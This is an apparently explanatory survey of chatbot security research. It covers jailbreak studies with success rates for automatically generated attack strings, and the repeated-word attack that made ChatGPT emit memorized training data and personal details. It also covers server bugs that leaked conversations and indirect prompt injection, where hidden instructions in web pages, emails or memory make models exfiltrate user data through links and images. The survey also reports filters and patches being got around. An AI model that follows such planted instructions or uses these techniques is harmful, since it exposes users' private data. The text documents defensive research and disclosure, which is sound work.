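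Claude's results also show the limits of training against known attacks. It refused every request framed as role play, including a harmless one, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. One popular role-play prompt worked on three quarters of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Yet Claude was about as vulnerable as GPT-4 to the most effective combinations of attacks.

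A more capable model can be easier to attack in some ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller OpenAI model, could rarely decode requests in Base64, and the attack succeeded on only 3 percent of them. GPT-4 could decode them, and the attack succeeded on 34 percent. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, will miss a harmful request written in it.

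The two causes remain a hypothesis, because the researchers could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for the failures are not well understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques gave evidence for mismatched generalization.

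Wei and colleagues followed something close to coordinated disclosure. They sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic before submitting the paper and coordinated with both companies again before releasing it. They described their strongest attacks only in general terms and left out the prompts. Both companies acknowledged the work, but the paper does not report any fix. It is not clear what a fix would have been, since the researchers attributed the weakness to the training method and not to a particular error.

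### Attacks built on open models

Writing jailbreaks by hand takes time, and earlier in 2023 one team had reported that automatic search could not reliably find them. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a method that could, which they described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program adds a string of text to the end of a forbidden request and edits it little by little, keeping the edits that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The program thus exploits competing objectives automatically, since a model that has begun to agree will probably go on to answer. The finished strings look mostly like gibberish.

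The program needs the model's weights to find promising changes, so it cannot run on a closed model such as GPT-4. The researchers ran it on Vicuna, a chatbot model with public weights, and in one case on both Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco. They optimized each string on 25 requests at once so that it would work on requests in general. Then they added the finished strings to 388 other harmful requests and sent the combined prompts to closed models.

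| Model | No attack | Best short string | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column gives the share of requests for which any of three short strings, or a longer one made by joining them, got the model to attempt the task. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures of 87.9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 percent for GPT-4. The researchers used a looser test for PaLM 2, taking eight answers to each request and counting a success if any one of them complied. But an attacker could also combine the strings with ordinary persuasion. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work.

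Surprisingly, strings made for one model also worked on others. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why the OpenAI models were so vulnerable but would not explain the results on PaLM 2 and Claude 1. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's authors, suggested in a talk that the models resemble each other because their developers all train them on large parts of the internet. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* reports his explanation and co-author Matt Fredrikson's view that the strings may exploit patterns in the training data that people don't notice.

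Zou and colleagues were cautious about reading the low rate for Claude 2 as a sign that alignment training was improving, because Claude 2 had less in common with Vicuna than GPT-3.5 did. A string made on an open model that imitated Claude might have worked more often. Anthropic's chat website also seemed to have a filter that rejected some requests before they reached the model. The researchers got past it in at least one case by first playing a word game with Claude 2 that replaced the key terms in the request.

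Before publishing, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They published the full method and released their code, though the paper prints only fragments of the strings. They reasoned that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared in print, and that any dedicated team would have found them. They also argued that manual jailbreaks were already so widespread that publication would add little harm for now. They expected the danger to grow as companies let chatbots act on their own, and wanted people to understand the risk before then. People still disagree about whether ease of rediscovery justifies publication.

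Zou and colleagues expected the vendors to block the strings published in the paper, and Science News reports that the vendors did update their chatbots against them. OpenAI told the magazine that it was always working to make its models more robust. But anyone could still use the released code to make new strings. Zou and colleagues doubted that the vendors could fix the underlying weakness. Researchers had known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could fool image-recognition programs, and ten years later the best defenses still made those programs slower and less accurate.

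Later in 2023, Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues proposed detecting gibberish attack strings with a filter based on perplexity, the measure that had helped to find memorized text in GPT-2. Random-looking strings have high perplexity, so a chatbot could reject requests that contain them. Less than two months later, Sicheng Zhu, also at Maryland, and his colleagues produced attack strings in readable English that got past the filter.

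Aounon Kumar of Harvard and his colleagues offered a defense with a mathematical guarantee. Their program systematically deletes tokens from a request and checks what is left each time. If an attacker has only added text to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions will be the original request, which the chatbot can detect and refuse. According to Science News, this takes a long time for long requests and does not cover attacks that reword the request itself.

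### Jailbreaks of newer models

Three years later, vendors had added many safeguards but had not eliminated jailbreaks. In an August 2026 opinion article arguing for better reporting channels, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers had found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models. The most recent one got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, to help with cyberattacks. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly known techniques, as Wei and colleagues had done in their strongest attacks. Experts found these jailbreaks, so the count does not show how often an ordinary user would succeed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also wrote that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, although several of the largest exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting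 flaws.

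## The word-repetition attack on ChatGPT, July to November 2023

Nasr and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and five universities, set out to learn why outsiders had recovered so much less training text than language models were known to have memorized. They built an automatic way to compare a model's output with terabytes of web text. When they used it on ChatGPT, they found that the chatbot would reproduce its training data if asked to repeat one word endlessly.

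### Extractable memorization and the 50-token test

Nasr and colleagues call a passage x from the training set extractably memorized if someone without access to that set can construct a prompt p for which

Gen(p) = x

where Gen is the procedure that turns a prompt into output. The equation for discoverable memorization looks the same, but there p has to be the text that really precedes x. An attacker who has never seen that text must find some other prompt.

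The definition needs a minimum length because any fluent model will sometimes write a common phrase that is also in its training data. Nasr and colleagues counted output as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched the training text exactly. To choose this number, they compared the largest public training sets with news articles written after those sets were complete. These articles could share a long passage with the older text only by quoting it or by coincidence. Apart from quotations, the researchers found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

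A 50-token match is very unlikely to occur by chance. As a rough estimate, suppose two writers on the same subject have a one in three chance of choosing the same next token. The chance that they agree 50 times in a row is then 1 in 3⁵⁰, or about 1 in 7 × 10²³, while 9 terabytes of text contain only a few trillion places where a match could start. The estimate does not hold for monotonous text such as a list of numbers, so the researchers excluded passages with too little variety.

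They also needed a fast way to search, since they planned to check billions of tokens of output. They used a suffix array, an index of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the index lists the endings in this order: a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Any string that occurs in the word must begin one of these endings. To look for "nan", a program goes to the middle of the list, works out whether "nan" would come earlier or later, discards the other half and repeats. In a text of nine trillion characters, it needs only about 43 steps. The index was 45 terabytes, too large for one computer's memory, so the researchers divided it into 32 parts and loaded them in turn. Building the index and running every search took three weeks on one large rented machine.

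### What the open models gave away

The researchers first tested nine models whose developers had published the training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from it. They then tested models with secret training data by comparing their output with 9 terabytes of web text assembled from four public collections. This substitute surely lacked some of the actual training data, so the comparison undercounts how much of that data appeared in the output.

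| Model | Weights (billions) | Compared with | Share of output copied | Distinct 50-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | Its training data | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | Its training data | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | Its training data | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 6.9 | Its training data | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |
| RedPajama | 7 | Its training data | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
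| GPT-2 | 1.5 | Web text | 0.135% | 165,628 |
| OPT | 1.3 | Web text | 0.031% | 38,941 |
| Falcon | 7 | Web text | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| Mistral | 7 | Web text | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| LLaMA | 65 | Web text | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |

The last column overstates the number of separate passages because it counts overlapping sequences, and a copied passage of 60 tokens contains 11 of them. The totals still far exceed the 604 samples that researchers had confirmed by hand for GPT-2 in 2020. The attack on GPT-2 had used much the same method, but the checking had changed. When Nasr and colleagues generated 500 times as much text from the largest GPT-Neo model, they found over 30 million distinct sequences, totalling nearly a gigabyte.

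Nasr and colleagues could now compare the two kinds of memorization. An earlier study had given GPT-Neo the true openings of thousands of passages from the Pile, and the model had completed 5,010 of them. Nasr and colleagues found 1,799 of those, about 36 percent, in the output they had generated without using the training data. They also found 618 passages that the model had failed to complete from the true opening. So outsiders had been getting a good deal of training text all along and had mostly failed to recognize it. But about two thirds of the passages the model was known to have memorized had still not appeared after several hundred billion tokens of output, so the choice of prompt matters too.

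The two Pythia rows show that removing duplicates from training data does not always reduce copying. Pythia's developers trained each model size once on the full data and once on a deduplicated version, and the models trained on deduplicated data copied slightly more often. The researchers blamed the coarse method of deduplication, though they could not explain why the rate went up. Earlier experiments had cut copying by a factor of ten with a finer method, which deleted repeated strings as short as 50 tokens.

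How often models copied their training data varied widely between developers. Mistral's 7-billion-weight model copied about seven times as often as Falcon's model of the same size. Part of the difference may come from the web text, which could overlap more with one model's training data than with the other's, but Nasr and colleagues thought the difference was too large for overlap alone to explain. They also saw more copying in models that had been trained for longer. OPT had relatively little training for its size and copied little. LLaMA's developers trained it for longer than was efficient, to get a capable model that is cheap to run, and it copied much more.

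### ChatGPT under ordinary prompting

Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT through gpt-3.5-turbo, the version OpenAI sold to programmers. Their usual method did not suit it, because a chat product wraps the user's message in a template and has the model write a reply. A user who types half a sentence from a web page usually gets an answer instead of the other half. When the researchers typed the start of a passage about the BBC and asked ChatGPT to continue it, they got an apology and a remark that the information was incomplete. They later showed the model had memorized that passage.

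For a fair comparison, the researchers asked ChatGPT to copy out five random tokens and continue from there. They did this several thousand times and collected 50 million tokens. Only 0.02 percent of the tokens were in passages of 50 tokens or more copied from training data. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that follows instructions but is not built for conversation, had a rate of 0.85 percent, over 40 times as high. Taken alone, these results would have suggested that alignment training had almost stopped ChatGPT from reproducing its training data.

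### Divergence

If a user asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly, it usually did so a few hundred times and then began to write something else. Nasr and colleagues call this divergence. The new text read like a web page, or often several run together, rather than a chatbot's reply. In one example they printed, the repeated word gives way to reviews of fantasy novels. The model copied a long list of one author's books exactly from the web, but it presumably made up a plot summary in which the heroine is torn between a man named Fowler and a soldier named Fowler.

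Most of the text after divergence was nonsense or invention, but ChatGPT produced memorized text about 150 times as often as under ordinary prompting, which would raise the rate from 0.02 percent to about 3 percent. In *Extracting GPT’s Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) quotes the researchers as saying that over 5 percent of the output was copied in their most effective setup.

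OpenAI has not published how it built the model, so the researchers could only speculate about the cause. Developers typically join many documents into one long sequence for training, with a special token between them. The next document usually has nothing to do with the last, so the model learns to disregard everything before that token. OpenAI prevents users from sending this token because it could make the model ignore its instructions. The researchers' main suggestion is that a long run of one repeated token has a similar effect, so the model continues as though a new document had begun, and the earlier conversation, including the request to repeat a word, no longer influences what it writes.

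They looked for this effect in LLaMA, whose weights they could inspect. As they repeated a token, the vectors LLaMA computed at each repetition became more and more like the one it computes at the start of a text. This did not happen with ordinary text. The result is decent evidence that repetition can cause a reset. But LLaMA is a different model, and it did not produce training data when it diverged, so the reset alone cannot explain what happened with ChatGPT.

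ChatGPT may have memorized more text. Developers who train a model for longer than is efficient can run out of good text and have to reuse the same text several times, which increases memorization. Nasr and colleagues confirmed this on research models trained with different numbers of passes through their data. It is not known whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way.

The repeated word also had to be a single token. The researchers measured this on the instruct model, because OpenAI's interface showed its probabilities. After 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. With words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99 percent after several thousand repetitions. The researchers had no explanation for this. The choice of word also mattered, and one word led ChatGPT to produce training data 164 times as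 often as another.

### What came out for $200

Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages with $200 worth of queries. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters, and several hundred were longer than 1,000. They included complete poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code, the abstract of an article in Nature and material from dating sites. A reporter traced some of the published examples to CNN, Goodreads, WordPress blogs, a casino wholesaler and anonymous comments in 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. The best proof that ChatGPT was copying is that it produced random strings a model can't guess, such as a Bitcoin address and web links with long meaningless codes in them.

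Some of the passages contained personal data. One was the email signature of a company's founder, with a mobile number. To measure how common this was, the researchers searched 15,000 outputs for phone numbers, addresses, social media names, birthdays and similar details, using both fixed patterns and a language model. They then checked whether each result appeared in their 9 terabytes of web text. They found matches in 16.9 percent of all outputs, or 85.8 percent of those that seemed to contain personal data. The details in the rest were probably hallucinations, although their source may have been missing from the web text.

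The 16.9 percent figure applies to what ChatGPT produced under attack, not to its ordinary replies. An output counted if it contained even one personal detail. The check was less strict for common names, which appear in any large collection of web pages, than for full phone numbers, which rarely match by accident. Nasr and colleagues reported recovering data on dozens of people.

The researchers also could not choose whose data appeared. This is consistent with an earlier study in which Li and colleagues tried and failed to get named people's phone numbers from ChatGPT. The model had memorized some phone numbers, but there was no known way to get a particular person's number from it. Nasr and colleagues warned that someone might still find a stronger attack that could be aimed at a chosen target.

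The researchers also checked the automatic test by hand. They cut 494 outputs into 50-token pieces and searched for each piece on Google. They found 150 of the outputs on the web, compared with the 70 that the automatic test found in their own collection. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the hand search included near-exact copies and could turn up pages that OpenAI never used. Still, the automatic test probably missed around half of the memorized output.

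Peter Gerdes, a reader who commented on Schneier's post, raised a different objection, that the definition of extractable memorization does not require the attacker to know which outputs are real training text. An attacker without a 9-terabyte collection to search has text in which most of the apparent facts may be false. Nasr and colleagues had anticipated this. They scored each output with the perplexity and compression test that researchers had used on GPT-2, and concluded that the score identifies memorized text with high precision. But the precision they report, measured by web search, is only a little over 30 percent, so someone relying on the score could be wrong about two times in three. The objection therefore has some force for ordinary prose, but less for contact details, since anyone can test a phone number by calling it.

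### Estimating how much ChatGPT had memorized

Nasr and colleagues stopped after spending $200, so they had to estimate how much more they would have found with a larger budget. Ecologists face a similar problem when estimating how many fish live in a lake. If they mark and return 100 fish, then later catch 50 and find marks on 10, they estimate that the lake holds 100 × 50 / 10, or 500 fish. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. A language model produces some memorized passages far more often than others, so the same passages keep recurring and the estimate is too low.

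The Good-Turing method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does not need that assumption. In its simplest form, it estimates

chance that the next find is new = (items seen exactly once) / (all finds so far)

Suppose an attacker has made ten finds. Passage A came up four times, passage B three times, and passages C, D and E once each. Three of the ten finds were passages seen only once, so the estimated chance that the eleventh will be new is 3/10. A computer can then simulate the eleventh find, update the counts, and continue for millions of steps to predict the total number of different passages.

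For ChatGPT, this procedure gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. The researchers advised readers not to use this figure, calling it "likely an exceptionally poor estimate". Over 93 percent of the passages had come up only once, which suggests that many more remained but gives little basis for estimating how many. The researchers had tested the method on GPT-Neo, where they could check its predictions by generating more text. Its estimates were too low until they had about 500 million examples, over a thousand times as many as they had from ChatGPT.

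The researchers preferred to compare how quickly the models produced new passages. ChatGPT did so faster than any of the open models. They reasoned that if new passages became rarer in roughly the same way as they did with GPT-Neo, ChatGPT had memorized hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. This is an educated guess, since nobody knew whether the two models behave alike over such a long run. In the paper's abstract, the researchers claim to show that an attacker can extract gigabytes from models including ChatGPT, but they extracted only several megabytes from ChatGPT.

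### From discovery to publication

On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt contained the same word several times. On July 31, he and his colleagues ran their first analysis and saw that long stretches of the strange output were also in the Pile. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on August 30, waited 90 days, citing Google Project Zero's policy, and published on November 28. They also sent drafts to the developers of the open models they had tested.

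In early August several other people also found that repetition made ChatGPT produce odd text, and one of them, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist, posted about it on Twitter. According to Nasr and colleagues, who had missed it themselves at first, these people did not realize that some of the text was training data. Security engineers at Dropbox, the file storage company, had run into a related problem in April. On July 19 they published *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023), about inputs that interfere with a chatbot's instructions, and in August they added research on repeated characters. The engineers took the strange replies for hallucinations.

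Ordinary users also came across this behavior. BGR's *This Bizarre Trick Broke ChatGPT's Computer Brain* describes a Reddit user who asked for one letter over and over and got what looked like text from a French bulldog breeder's website. A blogger guessed in flyingpenguin's *Keyword Attacks Break ChatGPT* that such output came from OpenAI's training data.

The exploit was therefore already public for much of the embargo. The researchers withheld only their evidence of what the strange text was and how much of it there might be. This probably still gave some protection, because people who thought the text was nonsense had little reason to collect it. But such an embargo depends on nobody else working out what the text is, and several people had seen it.

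In the paper, the researchers thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the flaw but do not describe what the company did. When a reporter for 404 Media tried the attack after publication, ChatGPT refused the request. A reporter for The Decoder got mixed results, described in *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. Through OpenAI's own interface, GPT-3.5 repeated the word and leaked nothing, and GPT-4 blocked the request. But a copy of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service still broke off into random text, although the reporter could not confirm that it was training data. A developer's fix may not reach every company that sells the same model.

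In early December, ChatGPT began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a possible breach of OpenAI's rules, according to 404 Media's article *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI did not immediately answer 404 Media's questions, and CPO Magazine noted that the company had made no public statement about the research. This left outsiders unsure how fully OpenAI had fixed the problem.

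### Blocking the exploit and fixing the vulnerability

Nasr and colleagues argued that OpenAI had blocked one exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *Simple Attack Allowed Extraction of ChatGPT Training Data* quotes their reasoning that language models memorize training data and can diverge, and that fixing either flaw is much harder than writing a filter. A filter that rejects repeated words addresses neither flaw, so a completely different prompt might still extract the same memorized text.

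Their experiments support the claim about memorization. They took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced under attack, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5 percent exactly, while the instruct model completed 75 percent of the same passages. OpenAI had trained the two models differently after the initial stage, so both must have learned the passages during that stage, and ChatGPT's later training had hidden them without removing them. A company that tested its chatbot in the standard way, by prompting it with the openings of known training texts, would therefore have found almost no memorized text. Testers would need the model as it was before alignment training, which OpenAI did not make available to outsiders.

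Breitenbach and Wood (2024), engineers at Dropbox, tested the filter and reported in *Bye Bye Bye* that it checked for repetitions of a single token, the kind used in the published attack. In January 2024 they found short two-token strings that made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge when repeated. Nasr and colleagues had never seen strings of several tokens work.

The evidence that this new variant leaked training data is weaker than for the original. GPT-3.5 produced text that matched the manual of a programming tool, but the longest exact match the engineers list is 43 tokens, below the 50-token minimum that Nasr and colleagues required. GPT-4 produced part of the Book of Genesis nearly word for word, but that text will appear many times in any large model's training data. OpenAI still accepted both findings as training data extraction. The engineers reported them on January 24, and by January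 29 the filter also blocked repeated strings of several tokens. OpenAI asked for a 90-day embargo, then let Dropbox publish early, on March 19.

A small change to the prompt was enough to get around a narrow patch, which supports the warning about such patches. It does not establish the broader claim, because Dropbox's variant still relied on repetition and OpenAI blocked it within five days by widening the same filter. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) provided better support for the broader claim by adding a second kind of attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. Other companies also had to fix the problem themselves. The security company Palo Alto Networks later tested several chatbot products and found one that was still vulnerable to repeated tokens.

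In principle, OpenAI could defend more thoroughly by comparing each reply with its own training data before sending it, much as the researchers did with their substitute for that data. This would catch long copied passages whatever the prompt, but it would miss a phone number, which is far shorter than 50 tokens, unless the company set the minimum match length so low that it also blocked ordinary phrases.

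### Whether public text can leak

One objection is that ChatGPT gave away nothing secret. OpenAI took its training text largely from the public internet, so SecurityWeek suggested that the exposure of phone numbers and email addresses might not be very problematic. The researchers' method strengthens this objection, because they could confirm a leak only by finding the same text in a public collection or through Google, and so could not have identified private text. They found no sign that ChatGPT was revealing its users' conversations, but they had no means of looking for it.

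The immediate harm was small. A spammer with $200 would do better to buy a mailing list or scrape addresses from websites than to search ChatGPT's output for the details of a few dozen people he had not chosen.

But text that was once public may not be public now, as with the piano teacher's deleted post. The researchers searched archives, so a match shows only that a page was online when someone copied it. They did not count how many of their examples had disappeared from the web, so the size of this problem is unknown.

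Publishing a text also does not give others the right to copy it. Some of the poems and passages of fiction that ChatGPT reproduced are presumably still under copyright. AI companies defend their use of such work partly by arguing that a model learns from text and does not replicate it. The Decoder asked whether courts hearing copyright claims against OpenAI would regard the attack as a security problem or as a function of the system.

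The objection also depends on what the developer used for training. The attack doesn't require the memorized text to have come from the web. If a hospital trained a chatbot on its patients' records, the records would be in the weights, just as the bulldog breeder's sales pitch was, and alignment training might hide them from the hospital's own testers. Nasr and colleagues advised developers not to train or deploy language models for privacy-sensitive uses "without extreme safeguards".

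## Leaks of users' conversations, 2023 to 2026

A stranger can obtain someone's chatbot conversation even if the model has memorized nothing. The conversation passes through the company's website and servers, sits in the model's input beside text that other people wrote, and reaches the user over an encrypted connection that others can watch. Researchers have found leaks at each of these points. University researchers mostly described weaknesses that many chatbots shared, while security companies and independent researchers mostly found flaws in specific products, usually ChatGPT.

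### Faults in websites and servers

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library its servers used to fetch users' data from a cache. The cache stores recently used information so that the servers don't have to search the main database each time.

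The servers kept a pool of open connections to the cache and reused them. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for answers. Suppose Anna's browser asks for her chat titles, and the request is canceled after the server has sent it to the cache but before the server has collected the answer. Her titles stay in the queue. When the server next uses that connection for Ben, it gives him Anna's answer. If he also asked for chat titles, the answer looks valid and he sees hers, but if he asked for a different type of data, he gets an error message.

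At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI had made a server change that caused many more canceled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2 percent of active paying subscribers, including names, email and postal addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. OpenAI believed that strangers had seen the details of very few subscribers, because someone would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours.

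OpenAI wrote a patch for the library, and its maintainers released it. The company also made its servers check that data from the cache belonged to the user requesting it. This check matters more than the patch because it should stop the same kind of mix-up even if a different bug causes it.

Acting on press reports of the leak, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI on March 30, 2023, from processing the data of people in Italy. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). On April 11 the Garante suspended the ban on condition that OpenAI make a set of changes.

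In November 2024, long after OpenAI had fixed the bug, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. One charge was that OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 leak, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required it to do. The others concerned the legal basis for training on personal data, the privacy policy, age checks and an earlier information campaign that OpenAI had not carried out.

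OpenAI appealed, and on March 18, 2026, Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the decision on grounds of jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with its only EU establishment in one member state deals with that state's regulator in cross-border cases. The Irish regulator formally took on this role for OpenAI on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante brought its charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that it should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland. The ruling does not settle whether OpenAI should have reported the leak.

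Within days of the March outage, outside researchers reported more faults in ChatGPT's website. An attacker could send a user a specially formed link that made OpenAI's servers store the user's private data where the attacker could fetch it. OpenAI fixed the fault, but a researcher named Fathi got around the fix and found he could read full chats as well as their titles. He then worked with the company until it had closed every route, according to SecurityWeek.

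In July 2025, strangers could find thousands of ChatGPT conversations through Google and other search engines. BeyondMachines attributes this to a feature that let users share chats through a link. Nothing had malfunctioned, but many users presumably assumed that only people with the link would see the chat. OpenAI soon withdrew the option that allowed search engines to list shared chats.

On June 4, 2026, the security company Zenity reported a flaw that let an attacker create an AI agent inside a victim's company account if the victim clicked the attacker's link. The agent had the victim's access and followed the attacker's instructions. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, OpenAI fixed the flaw within four days by removing the part of the web address that made the attack possible.

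The most serious of these faults to become public was another problem with shared links, which the security company Parameter found in October 2026. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how Goyal's team created a ChatGPT conversation that took over the account of any signed-in user who opened it. The attack combined two individually harmless features, a graph and a preview of a small web page.

A preview may contain anyone's code, so ChatGPT ran it in a frame that the browser treats as a separate website. Code in the frame could not read the ChatGPT page around it, but it could send messages to that page. The graph loaded a mathematics library called MathLive, which includes an on-screen keyboard. The keyboard accepted messages without checking where they came from, so the preview could use it to insert content into the main page. ChatGPT ran scripts only from a short list of approved sites,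 but the researchers found an approved site that would return any code they chose.

Their code could then do anything the signed-in user could. In tests, it listed the victim's conversations, opened one that the victim had never shared, and sent text from it to an outside server. At first the victim had to click a preview button, but in the final version the victim only had to open the link.

Parameter reported the flaw on October 18. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its severity rating on October 21 and blocked the attack on October 26. Parameter had tested only its own accounts and saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw against real users, according to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026). OpenAI paid $5,000, which Willison (2026) called "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious".

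Parameter published its account on October 28, two days after OpenAI's fix. MathLive, the third-party library that contained the flaw, did not change its default setting until October 31. That day's release made its keyboard accept messages only from its own site unless a developer allows others. By waiting for OpenAI's fix, Parameter protected ChatGPT's users, but other websites that used MathLive may have been exposed to a published flaw for three days.

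### Instructions planted in what the model reads

None of these leaks was caused by the model itself, but a model can also leak data by following an attacker's instructions. *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a February 2023 paper by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, described this kind of attack and named it indirect prompt injection. The team came from Saarland University, the CISPA research center in Germany and the security company sequire technology.

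Earlier work on prompt injection had mostly treated the user as the attacker, as in Kevin Liu's case. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model can search the web or read email, an attacker can reach strangers' conversations. They compared letting a model read outside text to running untrusted code on a computer.

Researchers tested attacks that place instructions in the web pages and emails a chatbot reads, using Bing Chat and test applications they built with OpenAI's models. In one test, hidden text on a web page instructed Bing Chat to draw out the user's real name and then offer a link containing it. If the user clicked, the attacker's server would receive the name. The researchers suggested that a government could use this to identify journalists. In another test, an email instructed a model that managed a mailbox to send the same email to the user's contacts, so the attack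 spread like a computer worm. The researchers stored the Bing Chat test pages on their own computers, so no other user came across them. They showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked.

A planted instruction can leak a conversation only if the model also has some way to send it out. Willison wrote in May 2025 that a system has "a nasty security hole" if it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a means of sending information out. For example, a man might tell a chatbot about his drinking and then ask it to summarize a web page that contains malicious instructions. If the chatbot cannot contact anyone but him, those instructions could spoil his summary but could not leak the conversation.

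Chatbots can send information to outsiders in many ways, some less obvious than email. Requesting a web page, for example, sends information because the site's owner sees the full address requested. OpenAI explains that an attacker can trick a model into requesting an address with private data added to the end, and then read that data in the site's logs. Images can leak data in the same way, and are more dangerous than links because the user's browser may load an image as soon as it appears in the reply, without a click.

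Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the image channel to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May by telling browsers generally not to load images from outside sites, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. OpenAI had no bug bounty program then, and he found little interest there in fixing the problem.

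In November 2023 he built a tic-tac-toe game as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own instructions. The game sent everything the player typed to an outside server. He reported it on November 13, and two days later OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable". He published the flaw after two more messages went unanswered. OpenAI then made ChatGPT check each image address before displaying it. The check still let some outside addresses through, and the iPhone app did not have it at first, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*. Microsoft's fix was probably better as well as faster, because a general ban on outside images does not require anyone to judge which addresses are safe.

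The planted text in these demonstrations was in ordinary language, so a careful user or a filter might have recognized it. In October 2024, *Imprompter*, by Fu, Li and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, described a way to disguise it. They started with a plain instruction to collect personal details from the conversation and send them out as part of an image address. They then used an automatic search, similar to the one Zou and colleagues had used for jailbreaks, to turn the instruction into apparent gibberish that the model still followed.

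Like Zou's team, Fu and colleagues ran the search on open models and tried the resulting strings on public chatbots. The attack succeeded nearly 80 percent of the time on Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. An attacker could offer such a string online as a prompt for improving a job application, and nobody who pasted it in could tell what it did. Fu and colleagues reported the flaw to Mistral on September 9, 2024, and four days later the company stopped Le Chat from displaying outside images. The change closed that channel for leaking data but did not make the model ignore such strings.

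Security companies kept finding new ways to get data out of ChatGPT. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* described seven flaws and attack techniques. One bypassed OpenAI's check on links. The check allowed addresses belonging to Microsoft's Bing, but some Bing addresses forward the visitor to another site, so an attacker could use one to hide the real destination. Another technique made ChatGPT save the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory, where they would affect later conversations until someone deleted them. OpenAI had fixed only some of the flaws by the time of publication, according to Express Computer's *Seven Critical Vulnerabilities Open ChatGPT to Data Theft and Hijacking*.

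In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and other sources to write reports. OpenAI blocked the attack, but Radware soon found a way past the block. Radware called the new version ZombieAgent, and OpenAI patched it on December 16, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

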